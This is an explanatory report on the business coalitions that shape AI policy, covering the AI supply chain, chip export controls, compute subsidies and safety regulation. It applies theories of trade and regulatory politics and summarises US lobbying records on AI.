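# Which business coalitions shape national AI policy, and what they want

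## What is a business coalition, and which AI policies do they fight over?

A business coalition is a group of firms or trade associations that press a government for the same policy. Its members need not coordinate or share a reason. For example, a chipmaker may oppose an export rule because it loses sales, while an investor may oppose the same rule out of a general dislike of regulation. In AI, coalitions fight mainly over export controls on advanced chips, public support for computing power, and safety regulation. A company's allies in one area are often its opponents in another, largely because of how each company earns its money, which depends on its place in the AI supply chain.

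### The AI supply chain

The chain begins with toolmakers, which sell machinery to chip factories. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and it is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales reached €11.7 billion and its net income was €4.96 billion. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned production.

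Chip designers mostly own no factories. Nvidia, the largest, pays other companies to manufacture its designs and sells the finished chips, often as complete racks of servers. AMD, its main rival, works the same way. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Almost 75% of its revenue remained after production costs.

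The factories belong to companies such as TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips to other companies' designs for a fee. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Three other manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, sell the fast memory that TSMC joins to each processor.

Hyperscalers buy the chips, house them in very large data centres and rent out the computing time. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the biggest. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in that quarter, more than half its data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

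Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models and sell access through subscriptions and usage-based fees. Their largest expense is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. A rule that makes chips scarcer or more expensive therefore affects these firms quickly.

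Deployers are businesses that use AI but earn their money some other way. JPMorgan Chase lends money and General Motors sells cars, and for both, AI is a tool and a cost. Deployers are the most varied group in the chain. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sorts the organisations that lobbied the US government on AI in 2023 into 17 industries.

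Other companies supply these firms with money and electricity. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz buy stakes in young AI companies and profit if those stakes gain value, while banks earn interest on loans for data centres. Generating companies such as Constellation and Vistra sell electricity, which has become a bottleneck. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu's (2026) study in *Artificial Intelligence* of how concentrated each step of the chain is.

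Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that purpose. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
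|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet printing machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | three largest firms together, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The last row is a rough proxy because it relies on traffic through a single platform that routes requests to many models, but the trend down the table is steep enough to hold despite that. Near the top, a government can steer a whole technology by regulating one company, and that company has a strong reason to fight back on its own. Near the bottom, many firms each bear a small part of a rule's cost.

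Many of the largest firms work at several steps of the AI supply chain at once. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements divided the chain into five layers and read the annual filings of the biggest listed American AI companies. The average company worked in two layers in the early 2000s and in three to four by the early 2020s. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, so it is both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia.

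Suppliers and customers also disagree over who should bear the risk of the AI boom. The more capacity TSMC builds for Nvidia, the more it stands to lose if demand falls. Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* finds this tension at each layer of the supply chain. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but the point doesn't depend on its stake. Two firms can lobby together for a subsidy and still bargain over how to divide the money.

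### Three areas of policy

An export control forbids a sale abroad or makes it depend on a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

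A compute subsidy is public money, tax relief, credit or infrastructure that lowers the cost of chip factories or data centres. One example is the US Section 48D tax credit, which covers up to 35 per cent of a company's investment in a US factory for chips or chipmaking equipment, up from 25 per cent before 2026. Companies can take the credit as a direct payment, according to BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies* (2026). Construction must start by 31 December 2026. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill in November to extend that deadline by five years, according to Park's *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24. Cornyn is a Republican from Texas, where Samsung has factories, and Kelly is a Democrat from Arizona, where TSMC has factories.

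It is easier to see who receives such a credit than who gains from it. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Section 48D a data-centre subsidy and wants Congress to let it lapse. But the credit subsidises data centres only to the extent that cheaper factories lead to cheaper chips. With supply as tight as it was in 2026, chip companies could keep much of the saving.

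Safety regulation is law that makes AI developers test, disclose, report or limit dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Companies argue over what such laws should contain and just as hard over which government may pass them. The major AI companies and the Trump administration prefer one federal standard to a law in each state, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Overriding state laws with a national law on the same subject is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but gave up after Republican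 senators objected. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, though only Congress can make preemption last beyond one presidency.

### Interest, position and influence

Arguments about corporate power tend to confuse a firm's interest, position and influence. Its interest is whatever would raise its profits, its position is what it asks for, and its influence is what changes because it asked. An outsider can estimate the interest from the company's accounts and read the position in its letters and testimony. Influence is much harder to assess, because the outsider has to judge what the government would have done if the company had not asked.

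Nvidia's dealings over China show the gaps between a company's interests, its lobbying and the results. Nvidia wants more buyers, and a leading Washington lobbying firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, disclosed work for it on the semiconductor trade. In late 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence authorisation bill, the NDAA. This sequence is consistent with influence, but also with the administration wanting the sales for its own reasons. The bureau did give one such reason when it justified the January rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The new policy did not guarantee revenue either. Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

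In 2025 Microsoft sided with Nvidia on one chip policy and against it on another, because it wanted a plentiful supply of chips and the freedom to put them where it liked. Early in the year both companies criticised the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license chip exports across the world. Microsoft wanted to build data centres abroad, and Nvidia wanted to sell the chips for them. Later that year Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to let American buyers purchase scarce chips before any went to China, and Nvidia opposed it.

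Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft supported, out of the defence bill. A few weeks later, the January rule required exporters to certify that no American order would be delayed, which is much of what the act's supporters had asked for. The rule's text does not show whether their campaign led to that requirement.

### The channels of pressure

Direct lobbying, in which a company's staff or a firm it hires argues its case to officials, is the easiest channel to see. Much of it is aimed at the executive branch as well as Congress. In 2023 the White House drew nearly twice as many AI lobbyists as any single federal agency, by Public Citizen's count. In December 2025 the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, whose clients include IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, joined technology executives at a televised White House meeting with the President and the Commerce Secretary. The visitors pressed for more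 exports of AI chips.

Trade associations let many firms make a single request together. Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* describes how SEMI, which represents companies across the chip supply chain, took its members' tax specialists to Congress in the summer of 2026 to ask for an extension of the Section 48D tax credit. SEMI also asked Congress to expand the credit to cover materials, gases, chemicals and chip design. A broader credit would benefit more of SEMI's members, but it would also cost the Treasury more.

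Agencies often invite comments on their rules, but the January rule on chip sales to China took effect without a comment period because US export law does not require one. Any company that shaped it did so by other means. In November 2026 the bureau issued another rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. It took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised cloud companies, chip designers and factories to consider objecting, directly or through trade associations, and suggested contesting the threshold for "significant" computing. Companies also had to know whom to persuade. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote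 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Companies can also act earlier, by spending on elections to influence who holds office. US law bars them from giving their own funds to federal candidates, but lets them give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that can spend any sum on an election as long as they don't give to candidates. A company can use a super PAC to help a friendly legislator or to oppose a hostile one as a warning to others, and the super PAC's advertisements need not mention AI.

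Companies also hire former lawmakers and congressional staff for their knowledge of procedure and their contacts. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, works at DLA Piper, a law firm that lobbies for OpenAI. Stewart Jeffries advised Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee on antitrust for seven years and later worked for Google. All of his own firm's registered clients in 2025 had business in AI, including Google, Amazon and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government.

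The last channel may not require lobbying. Governments want growth, jobs and tax revenue, and in a market economy private companies decide where to invest. Officials can therefore favour a large investor for fear of losing the investment, even if the investor has asked for nothing. Frost and colleagues estimated that the largest AI companies made 21 per cent of all capital expenditure by listed non-financial companies in the United States at the end of 2024. The share was 26 per cent in South Korea, 4 per cent in the Netherlands and 1 per cent in China. Politicians also value being associated with large investors. In December 2026, President Trump joined business leaders to break ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) celebrated the event.

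The dependence is mutual, since chip companies say they need the tax credit to make American factories profitable. Voters can also weaken this dependence. Wu (2026) reported in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* that by October 2026 a public backlash against data centres had brought tax credits for Meta under scrutiny in Congress.

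## What does research on trade and industrial policy predict?

Most of what researchers know about business coalitions comes from fights over tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Economists can estimate how much a tariff raises some people's incomes and lowers others', and the US Congress has voted on tariffs for two centuries. AI policy has no such record yet. Theories of trade politics can partly make up for this, although some of their assumptions fail for chips and AI models.

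### Class against industry

When trade grows, people may divide by class, with workers on one side and owners of capital on the other, or by industry, with steelworkers and steel companies together against imports. Rogowski (1987), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, argued that they divide by class. He combined the Stolper-Samuelson theorem of 1941 with a model of an economy with three factors of production: land, labour and capital. According to the theorem, trade raises the real income of people who own the factors that are abundant in their country compared with the rest of the world, and lowers the real income of people who own the scarce ones.

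Suppose a country has plenty of land but few workers. Trade brings in cheap goods that take a lot of labour to make. Home industries that make the same goods shrink and dismiss workers. The growing industries rely more on land, so they don't need all of those workers at the old wage. Wages then fall across the economy, including in industries that face no imports.

Rogowski added the assumptions that those who gain from trade press for more of it, that those who lose press for less, and that gainers turn some of their new wealth into political influence. He also assumed that no country is rich in both land and labour, which left four types of country. The table shows the coalitions he predicted for each type when trade expands, listing free traders first, and gives his examples from the late nineteenth century.

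| | Much land per worker | Little land per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in capital | Land and capital against labour | Capital and labour against land (Britain) |
| Poor in capital | Land against capital and labour (United States) | Labour against land and capital (Germany) |

The history fits the theory fairly well. German landowners and industrialists united behind tariffs, while American farmers wanted free trade and city dwellers wanted protection. Rogowski called the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". *Commerce and Coalitions* (1989), the book that grew out of the article, extended the test as far back as the ancient world and found some exceptions.

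*Trains, Trade, and Transformation*, a later study of American counties between 1880 and 1900, found a more complicated pattern. Where transport costs fell, the Democrats, then the party of free trade, lost vote share. Total farm values rose, as Rogowski would expect, but farmers became a smaller share of residents, which reduced their electoral influence.

A deeper problem is that the theorem assumes workers and capital can move freely between industries. If a steelworker can't easily get a job building aircraft, that worker's pay depends on how well the steel industry does. The specific-factors model instead assumes that some labour or capital is stuck in one industry. Owners and workers in an exporting industry then both gain from trade, while those in an industry that competes with imports both lose.

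The political scientist Michael Hiscox reconciled the two models by treating mobility as a matter of degree. He measured it by how much wages and profits differ between industries. If people and money can move easily, they leave low-paying industries for high-paying ones until the gap closes, so small gaps indicate high mobility. *Class Versus Industry Cleavages* (Hiscox 2001) applied the measure to the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Canada and Australia. Mobility rose through most of the nineteenth century as railways spread and factories replaced specialised crafts with unskilled work. It fell in the twentieth as production came to depend on specialised skills and equipment.

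In *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility*, Hiscox (2002) tested the idea on congressional votes on 30 major trade bills from 1824 to 1994. He compared how well a state's class makeup and its mix of exporting and import-competing industries explained its legislators' votes. The industry model did better in 1824–60 and 1970–94, when mobility was low. The class model did better in 1875–1913, when mobility was high, and the results for the years between were mixed. Parties were also more united when mobility was high. On a scale from 0 to 100, their unity in House votes on trade was 98.7 in 1890 and 33 in 1993.

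Politics can also change mobility, so cause and effect are harder to separate. Sweden's retraining programmes, for example, resulted from a bargain between broad classes and then kept mobility high. Hiscox replied that mobility followed similar trends in all six countries, which points to technology as the main cause. He also acknowledged that in American surveys from 1992 and 1996, people's skill level predicted their views on trade better than their industry did. Divisions between industries may therefore describe lobbying and legislation better than public opinion.

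AI hardware is an extreme case of specific capital. A machine that prints circuits on silicon can't make cars, so a chip factory is worth little if nobody wants chips. Hiscox's argument implies that export controls and subsidies for chip factories will divide business by industry, with workers mostly on their employers' side. A law against automating jobs would be different because it would affect workers in many industries at once.

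### Protection for sale

The specific-factors model identifies who wants protection, but not who gets it. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, treated protection as the result of a bargain. Industry lobbies offer politicians contributions that depend on the policy they choose. Politicians value the money, but they also value the welfare of voters, which tariffs reduce. The bargain gives each industry this tariff:

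t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

- t is the tariff, as a fraction of the world price.
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't.
- α is the share of the population that belongs to any industry's lobby.
- a is the value the government puts on a dollar of public welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions.
- z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same good.
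- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent.

The formula sets the tariff at the point where lobby members' net gain from another cent equals the weighted waste it causes. When the tariff rises by a cent, the owners of an industry with a lobby gain a cent on every unit they produce. Lobby members are also consumers, and as consumers they lose α of a cent per unit after counting their share of the tariff revenue, so the net gain per unit is I − α. The waste comes from imports that people would have bought at the world price but now go without. It grows with e, and its weight is a + α because the government cares about it and lobby members bear part of it.

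If α = 0.2, a = 50, z = 3 and e = 1.5, then (1 − 0.2) / 50.2 is about 0.0159 for an organised industry. Multiplying by 3 / 1.5 gives 0.0319, and solving for t gives a tariff of about 3.3 per cent. For an unorganised industry, the numerator is −0.2 instead of 0.8, so the tariff is about −0.8 per cent, which is an import subsidy. If the government valued welfare only five times as much as contributions (a = 5), the organised industry's tariff would be 44 per cent. If everyone belonged to a lobby, α would be 1 and all tariffs would be zero, because each lobby's gain would come from members of the others.

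The choice of 50 is close to an estimate from real data. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. They didn't use tariffs because governments negotiate those with one another, while the model describes a government acting alone. They estimated the government's weight on welfare at 0.98 and on contributions at 0.02, a ratio of 49. The pattern of protection across industries mostly matched the formula. Adding other likely causes, such as union membership and the concentration of sellers, didn't significantly improve the fit.

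The evidence has two weaknesses. Every American manufacturing industry gave some political money, so economists had to decide which ones counted as organised on trade. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) also showed that a simpler process could produce much the same estimates. In its simulation, the government protects an industry when imports surge, but only if the industry has a lobby. This undermines the estimate of *a* more than the broader claim that organising helps an industry win protection, because only organised industries get protection in either model.

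### From tariffs to export controls

With export controls, as with tariffs, a few companies with a great deal at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each have a little at stake. The United States also imposes many of its controls unilaterally, as the model assumes, though it presses allies to match them.

The main difference is that a tariff helps the domestic producer, while an export control takes customers away from it. The formula also covers exports, where a positive t means a subsidy. An organised exporter such as Nvidia should therefore get help with its foreign sales, not a control that blocks them. One explanation is that the model's measure of welfare omits national security. Officials who believe that a chip sale strengthens a military rival may block it at considerable cost to the seller, whatever the seller contributes.

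Domestic chip buyers may also support an export control, since blocking foreign sales can leave more chips at home or lower their price. This gives them a reason to oppose chipmakers. The control costs chipmakers little while other buyers are waiting for every chip, but much more once supply catches up with demand. Chipmakers may also worry that the control will help foreign rivals grow.

The model also assumes that the country is too small to affect world prices and that the government sets one tariff for a whole industry. Neither assumption fits advanced AI chips. A few companies dominate the market, and officials can approve one company's licence and refuse another's. Each exporter therefore has a reason to lobby for itself, even when its industry has a common position.

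### Why firms in one industry split

In 2003 the economist Marc Melitz explained why trade can help some firms in an industry and hurt others. Selling abroad has fixed costs, such as finding distributors and meeting foreign standards, and only the most productive firms can cover them. When trade barriers fall in both directions, those firms expand abroad, while less productive firms face more competition at home.

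The political scientist In Song Kim (2017) found the corresponding split in American lobbying reports. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially when customers didn't see competing products as interchangeable. A company with a distinctive product has less to fear from imports and more to gain from foreign customers. *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade* (Osgood 2016) found that product differences played the same role in industries' attitudes to 15 US trade agreements. Even in industries where the United States was at a disadvantage, some firms publicly supported the agreements.

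Where a firm buys its parts also affects whether it seeks protection from imports. Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2015) studied American manufacturers that asked the government for extra duties on imports they considered unfairly cheap. They reported that these firms generally did no trade with their own affiliates in the country they complained about. A firm that imported parts from its own factory there would be asking for duties on its own supplies.

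These studies rely on firms that take public positions, and lobbying has fixed costs, so small firms that oppose trade may be missing from the record. If so, the studies are a less reliable guide to what businesses want than to what officials hear. Large multinationals can also want different rules from one another. In the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement, Canon pressed for a looser rule than Xerox did on how much of a photocopier had to come from the region.

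Some of the sharpest conflicts are between companies that make an input and companies that use it. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many steel imports. Steelmakers and the steelworkers' union had campaigned together for protection, as the specific-factors model predicts. Companies that bought steel, including many small makers of car parts, organised against the tariffs through the Consuming Industries Trade Action Coalition. A study commissioned by the coalition estimated that higher steel prices had eliminated about 200,000 jobs in 2002, more than the steel industry employed. The tariffs caused only part of the price rise, so that figure overstates the job losses they caused.

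Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, more than a year early. Pressure from steel buyers was not the only reason, because by then the World Trade Organization had ruled against the tariffs and the European Union was threatening to retaliate. Buyers of an input often lose such contests because each one bears only a small part of the cost. Buyers of AI chips are in a stronger position because a few hyperscalers buy so many of the chips.

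For AI, this research suggests looking at each company's suppliers, customers and foreign sales before its industry label. Two developers that both sell access to models can disagree about a chip rule because only one designs its own chips, or about a safety law because only one publishes its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them.

### Finance and its allies

The political scientist Jeffry Frieden applied the idea of specific capital to finance in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Investors who can easily sell a holding and buy another abroad have little reason to fight for any one industry and care more about keeping their money free to move. The owner of a steelworks can't leave so easily and has more reason to demand government help. Mobile investors also have more influence because officials fear losing their investment.

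Much of finance is less mobile than this suggests. A bank with a ten-year loan against a data centre depends on that data centre, and a venture fund can't quickly sell its stake in a private AI company. Frieden's argument can cover these cases because it concerns how easily an asset can move, whatever kind of company owns it. A pension fund with shares in every industry should therefore care less about any AI rule than a venture investor with most of its money in AI companies. Hiscox made a similar point about diversified shareholders.

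Other businesses also have a stake in how governments treat finance. In *Capital United?*, Pagliari and Young (2015) asked which industries get help from outsiders when a government proposes to regulate them. They collected 19,597 letters responding to 630 public consultations between 1998 and 2013. Regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Switzerland had made the proposals, which concerned finance, energy, agriculture, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals.

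They first counted how many of the businesses that wrote came from outside the regulated industry. They then took a random sample of 193 consultations, read up to four letters from the industry and up to four from outsiders in each, and recorded whether each letter asked for stricter rules, looser rules or no change. An industry scored high on "business unity" if many outsiders wrote and mostly agreed with it. Agreement matters as well as numbers because outsiders may write to attack the industry.

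Pagliari and Young found that businesses were significantly more united behind finance than behind the other industries as a group, even after controlling for the year, the jurisdiction, press attention and the type of regulator. Manufacturers and other non-financial companies wrote in support of banks more than in support of drug companies or telecommunications firms. But there was no significant difference between finance and energy when the two were compared alone.

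The reason for this support is less clear. Every business needs credit, but Pagliari and Young found that rules for banks drew no more support in Europe than in the United States, even though European companies borrow more from banks. Nearly every business also needs telecommunications, yet that industry drew much less support than finance or energy. An industry's share of national output helped explain the pattern, but its share of employment didn't.

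Pagliari and Young acknowledge in *The Interest Ecology of Finance* that case studies written since the 2008 financial crisis describe opposition to finance from other businesses and from within the industry. This is compatible with their result, which is an average across many proposals and compares finance with other industries. But most of the data come from English-speaking countries, and letters show support but not whether it changed the rule. *Unity and conflict*, a study of six EU proposals on financial regulation, found that the industry's success depended partly on its unity. It also treated silence as a signal, since officials may conclude that companies that don't write don't care much.

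If other businesses come to depend on AI as they depend on credit and power, they may defend AI companies against regulation, but the telecommunications result is a reason not to assume they will. Their support should also vary with the rule. A bank has a reason to oppose a law that limits its use of AI in lending, but little reason to oppose one that applies only to the developers of the most capable models.

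### Rules that benefit the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a government can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices or hold back substitute products. His best-known test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

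*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses this argument against new laws for AI. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules meant to constrain them, because they have much more at stake in the details than an ordinary voter. He would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury. But the same imbalance can help companies block a law or weaken an existing one. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry over the public, is therefore a reason to examine what a law contains, but it doesn't show that having no new law is neutral.

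Stigler's theory also has trouble explaining deregulation. In 1980 Congress opened American trucking to more competition, although the main trucking association and the truck drivers' union wanted to keep the old system. Sam Peltzman had already modified the theory in 1976. He argued that elected officials need support from consumers as well as producers, so they usually give an industry only part of what it wants. An industry can lose its protection when the cost to everyone else grows too large. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any outcome is some kind of compromise.

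Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second group of supporters in 1983. His example was the American ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, and the two groups did not need to meet.

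The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" is easy to apply to anything, since nearly every law benefits some company, and finding that company doesn't make the law a bad one. The idea is more useful for explaining a law's form. Yandle pointed to the American clean-air rules of the 1970s, which effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions alone would have let power stations choose the cheapest method. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted scrubbers in particular, because the requirement removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

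The equivalent question about an AI safety law is whether it contains provisions that help one company and add little safety. A costly licence for every developer could protect large companies from small ones. A reporting duty that applies only above a high level of spending falls mostly on the large companies themselves. If a large developer supports the reporting duty, Stigler's theory is a weaker explanation than it would be for the licence, but it is still possible. The company may already do what the law requires, or may hope to avoid something stricter.

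### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses win most often on issues that voters pay little attention to. He studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, even though the countries' governments and economies were quite different. The subject was technical, and politicians could gain few votes from it and relied on business for expertise. Managers had less success on executive pay, which angered voters and received heavy newspaper coverage.

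However, companies can affect how salient an issue is. A company may keep a dispute quiet because it expects to win that way, or pay for advertisements that make an issue more prominent. If an issue attracts attention because business is already losing, the attention may not have caused the loss. Scandals and accidents partly address this problem, since they often make an issue prominent against the industry's wishes, and researchers can compare the industry's success before and after. Culpepper later worked with Taeku Lee on how reformers turn public anger at finance into new regulation, according to CES's conference panel summary, *Business Power and Finance*.

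Pagliari and Young measured press attention and found no significant link between it and business unity. Attention may therefore weaken an industry without driving away its allies, for instance by making politicians afraid to side with it. But their measure covered a whole industry over a year, so it could easily miss a week of bad headlines about a single proposal.

In AI policy, the definition of a chip's performance in an export rule gets very little public attention, while data centres that raise electricity bills get much more. The same company could get what it wants on the chip definition but not on the data centre, and the number of lobbyists it employs would not explain the difference. Studies of AI lobbying have begun to test this directly.

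### Six predictions about AI policy

Each of these predictions comes with the kind of evidence that would refute it.

1. On export controls and compute subsidies, companies will divide according to what they buy and sell, and workers will mostly side with their employers. Lasting conflict over these policies between chip companies and their own workers would be evidence for class divisions.

2. A chip seller will oppose an export control more strongly the more sales it can't replace elsewhere. Companies that buy chips will support the control while chips are scarce and lose interest once they aren't. If their support continued unchanged after the shortage, it would need another explanation.

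3. Compute subsidies will meet little organised opposition from business when taxpayers in general bear the cost, and more when it falls on an identifiable group, such as large electricity users. Owners of factories will lobby for them harder than diversified investors. A long campaign against chip subsidies by industries that pay no specific part of the cost would refute the first claim, and equally active pension funds would refute the second.

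4. Banks, manufacturers and other deployers will join AI developers in opposing rules that limit the use of AI or make it more expensive. They will mostly stay out of disputes over rules that bind only frontier developers. A large number of letters from deployers against a rule of that kind would contradict this.

5. A frontier developer will support a safety law when the law costs it less than it costs its rivals, and will lobby hardest over details such as thresholds and exemptions. The prediction fails if developers repeatedly back laws that put them at a disadvantage and keep backing them when passage is likely.

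6. Companies will get more of what they ask for on technical questions that voters ignore than on issues in the news. Equal success on both, for requests of similar size, would count against Culpepper's argument.

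## Who lobbies on AI, and what do the records show?

US law requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to report to Congress every three months. Each report lists the client, an estimate of the money involved, the subjects, the lobbyists' names and the parts of government they contacted. Most counts of AI lobbying in Washington come from these reports. They show that AI lobbying has grown rapidly since 2022 and that its clients come from nearly every industry. The reports are much less useful for estimating how much a company spent on AI lobbying, and they don't include its position.

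### The growth in AI lobbyists

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, has published the most detailed count of AI lobbyists in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). Tanglis and O'Grady searched lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They counted each lobbyist once a year. They separately counted lobbyist–client pairs, so a lobbyist with five clients counted five times.

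| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 |

The numbers of lobbyists and pairs changed little between 2020 and 2022. Then, in three years, the number of lobbyists grew by 168 per cent and the number of pairs by 265 per cent. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 68 to 406.

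Much of this growth probably comes from lobbyists who added AI to their other work. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Some may also have started to write "AI" for work they used to describe differently. But the search misses anyone who lobbied on data centres and wrote only "energy infrastructure".

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but their counts can't establish that. Companies also hire lobbyists because Congress is considering bills that affect them, so some of the growth may be a response to the threat of regulation.

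### Sectors and clients

Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbyist–client pairs in 2025, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

Software and services was the largest industry, with 200 companies and 1,448 lobbyists. It accounted for about 24 per cent of all 6,110 lobbyist–client pairs. Tanglis and O'Grady give its share of all AI lobbyists as 30 per cent, but that percentage covers only pairs at companies they could assign to an industry. Neither share includes Google or Meta, which the standard industry classification places in media and entertainment. That industry had 434 lobbyists, and financial services had 382.

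Andreessen Horowitz hired 42 of the lobbyists in financial services, more than any other client in the sector. This fits Frieden's argument about investors whose holdings are hard to sell. But the figure counts every lobbyist who mentioned AI at all, and the firm also invests in cryptocurrency and defence companies that have their own interests in Washington.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association with members in most industries, had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Intuit (best known for tax software) 51, and Amazon and Adobe 48 each. This ranking differs a lot from one based on how much each company stands to gain or lose from AI policy. Nvidia, for example, had 28 lobbyists, the same number as Walmart and fewer than its smaller rival AMD, which had 43.

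One reason is that the lobbyists work on many other subjects. The Chamber's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers subjects including drones, satellites, bank stress tests, drug patents and childcare. The same five people are listed on its pages about automated vehicles, overdraft fees and disability law. The mention of automated vehicles is enough for all five to count as AI lobbyists under Public Citizen's method.

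### Spending by quarter

The most recent lobbying reports cover July to September 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending for that quarter at $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) puts it at $5.8 million for the same quarter of 2025, so Meta's spending barely changed. Reports for the fourth quarter are due in January 2027.

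Spending by the newer lobbying operations grew much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier and 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. These figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

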